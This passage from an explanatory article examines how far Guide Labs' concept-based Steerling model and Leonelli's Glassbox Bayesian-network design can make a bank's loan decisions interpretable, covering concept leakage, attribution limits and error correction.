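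The developers tried to shrink the residual further but kept it because a smaller test model without one lost too much ability. They limited each token to 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts, so a bank's analyst could read a list of 160 contributions to the word "no", although the bank would still have to select a few for a refusal letter.

The list explains only the last step. The transformer that activates the concepts contains most of the parameters and is as opaque as any other. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, therefore describes Steerling as "not a fully transparent model". If "financial hardship" contributed heavily to a refusal, the analyst would still have to find out which part of the application activated it.

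For that, Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients, a post hoc tool that Bilodeau and colleagues showed can be no better than guessing at predicting the effect of a change. Steerling has an advantage here. It learned from text with missing words, so the bank can mask the applicant's debts and run the model again without giving it an unfamiliar kind of input.

Steerling can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs said when it released the model that users could trace an output to the training data that drove it, but Madsen and colleagues say in the technical report that the method measures similarity and does not show that a passage influenced the output.

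It is also uncertain how well the concepts match their names. Early in training, the developers fed the true labels into the concept layer to limit leakage, but they gradually stopped because a model in use has no such labels. Another language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its name, and the average was 3.81 out of 5. Training the model to follow instructions also increased the overlap between labelled and discovered concepts (a measure of their dependence rose from 1.55 to 2.86), which makes it harder to say which concept was responsible for an output.

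In a thread about the *Steerling-8B* release, a commenter worried that training concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The layer's design rules out concepts that have no effect, because every concept's contribution goes directly into the output. Leakage remains a risk, since a concept can affect the output under a misleading name.

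One way to test the concepts is to strengthen one and see whether the text changes accordingly. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for the quality of the writing. After the first stage of training, strengthening concepts directly gave a combined score of 1.02, while asking for the concept in the prompt gave 1.16. About a third of concepts never became active. Further training on this kind of edit raised the combined score to 1.15, about as good as prompting.

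Guide Labs also uses the concepts to find and suppress the causes of harmful outputs. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that leads the model to provide instructions for explosives. A bank could similarly suppress a concept for nationality and check whether any decisions change. Even if none do, nationality might still affect them through a discovered concept, the residual or a labelled concept whose name doesn't suggest it.

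The performance and interpretability figures for Steerling all come from Guide Labs. In June 2026 Guide Labs introduced Clarity, a platform that gives users access to the model. A lender considering Steerling would need to run its own tests for leakage on loan applications.

### Using a language model only to translate

If the bank needs a language model mainly because applicants send letters and payslips, it could have the model extract the facts and leave the decision to an interpretable model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes such a design, the Glassbox Framework. Experts first draw up a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how facts such as employment and income affect one another's probabilities. A language model then proposes values for those facts, the network calculates the result, and a language model puts it into words.

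The network can also catch some errors. If the language model extracts "unemployed" and "monthly salary of $4,000" from the same application, the network flags the conflict and prompts a second check of the documents. An applicant can challenge a particular fact or a link in the diagram, and the bank can then correct it.

Leonelli presents this as a research agenda and considers translating between language and the network the main unsolved problem. If the language model reads annual debt payments of $1,800 as monthly ones, the mistake may not conflict with anything in the network. The bank would refuse the applicant and tell her, accurately, that the decision was based on payments of $1,800 a month. But she could see that the figure was wrong, and the bank could correct it and recalculate her score.
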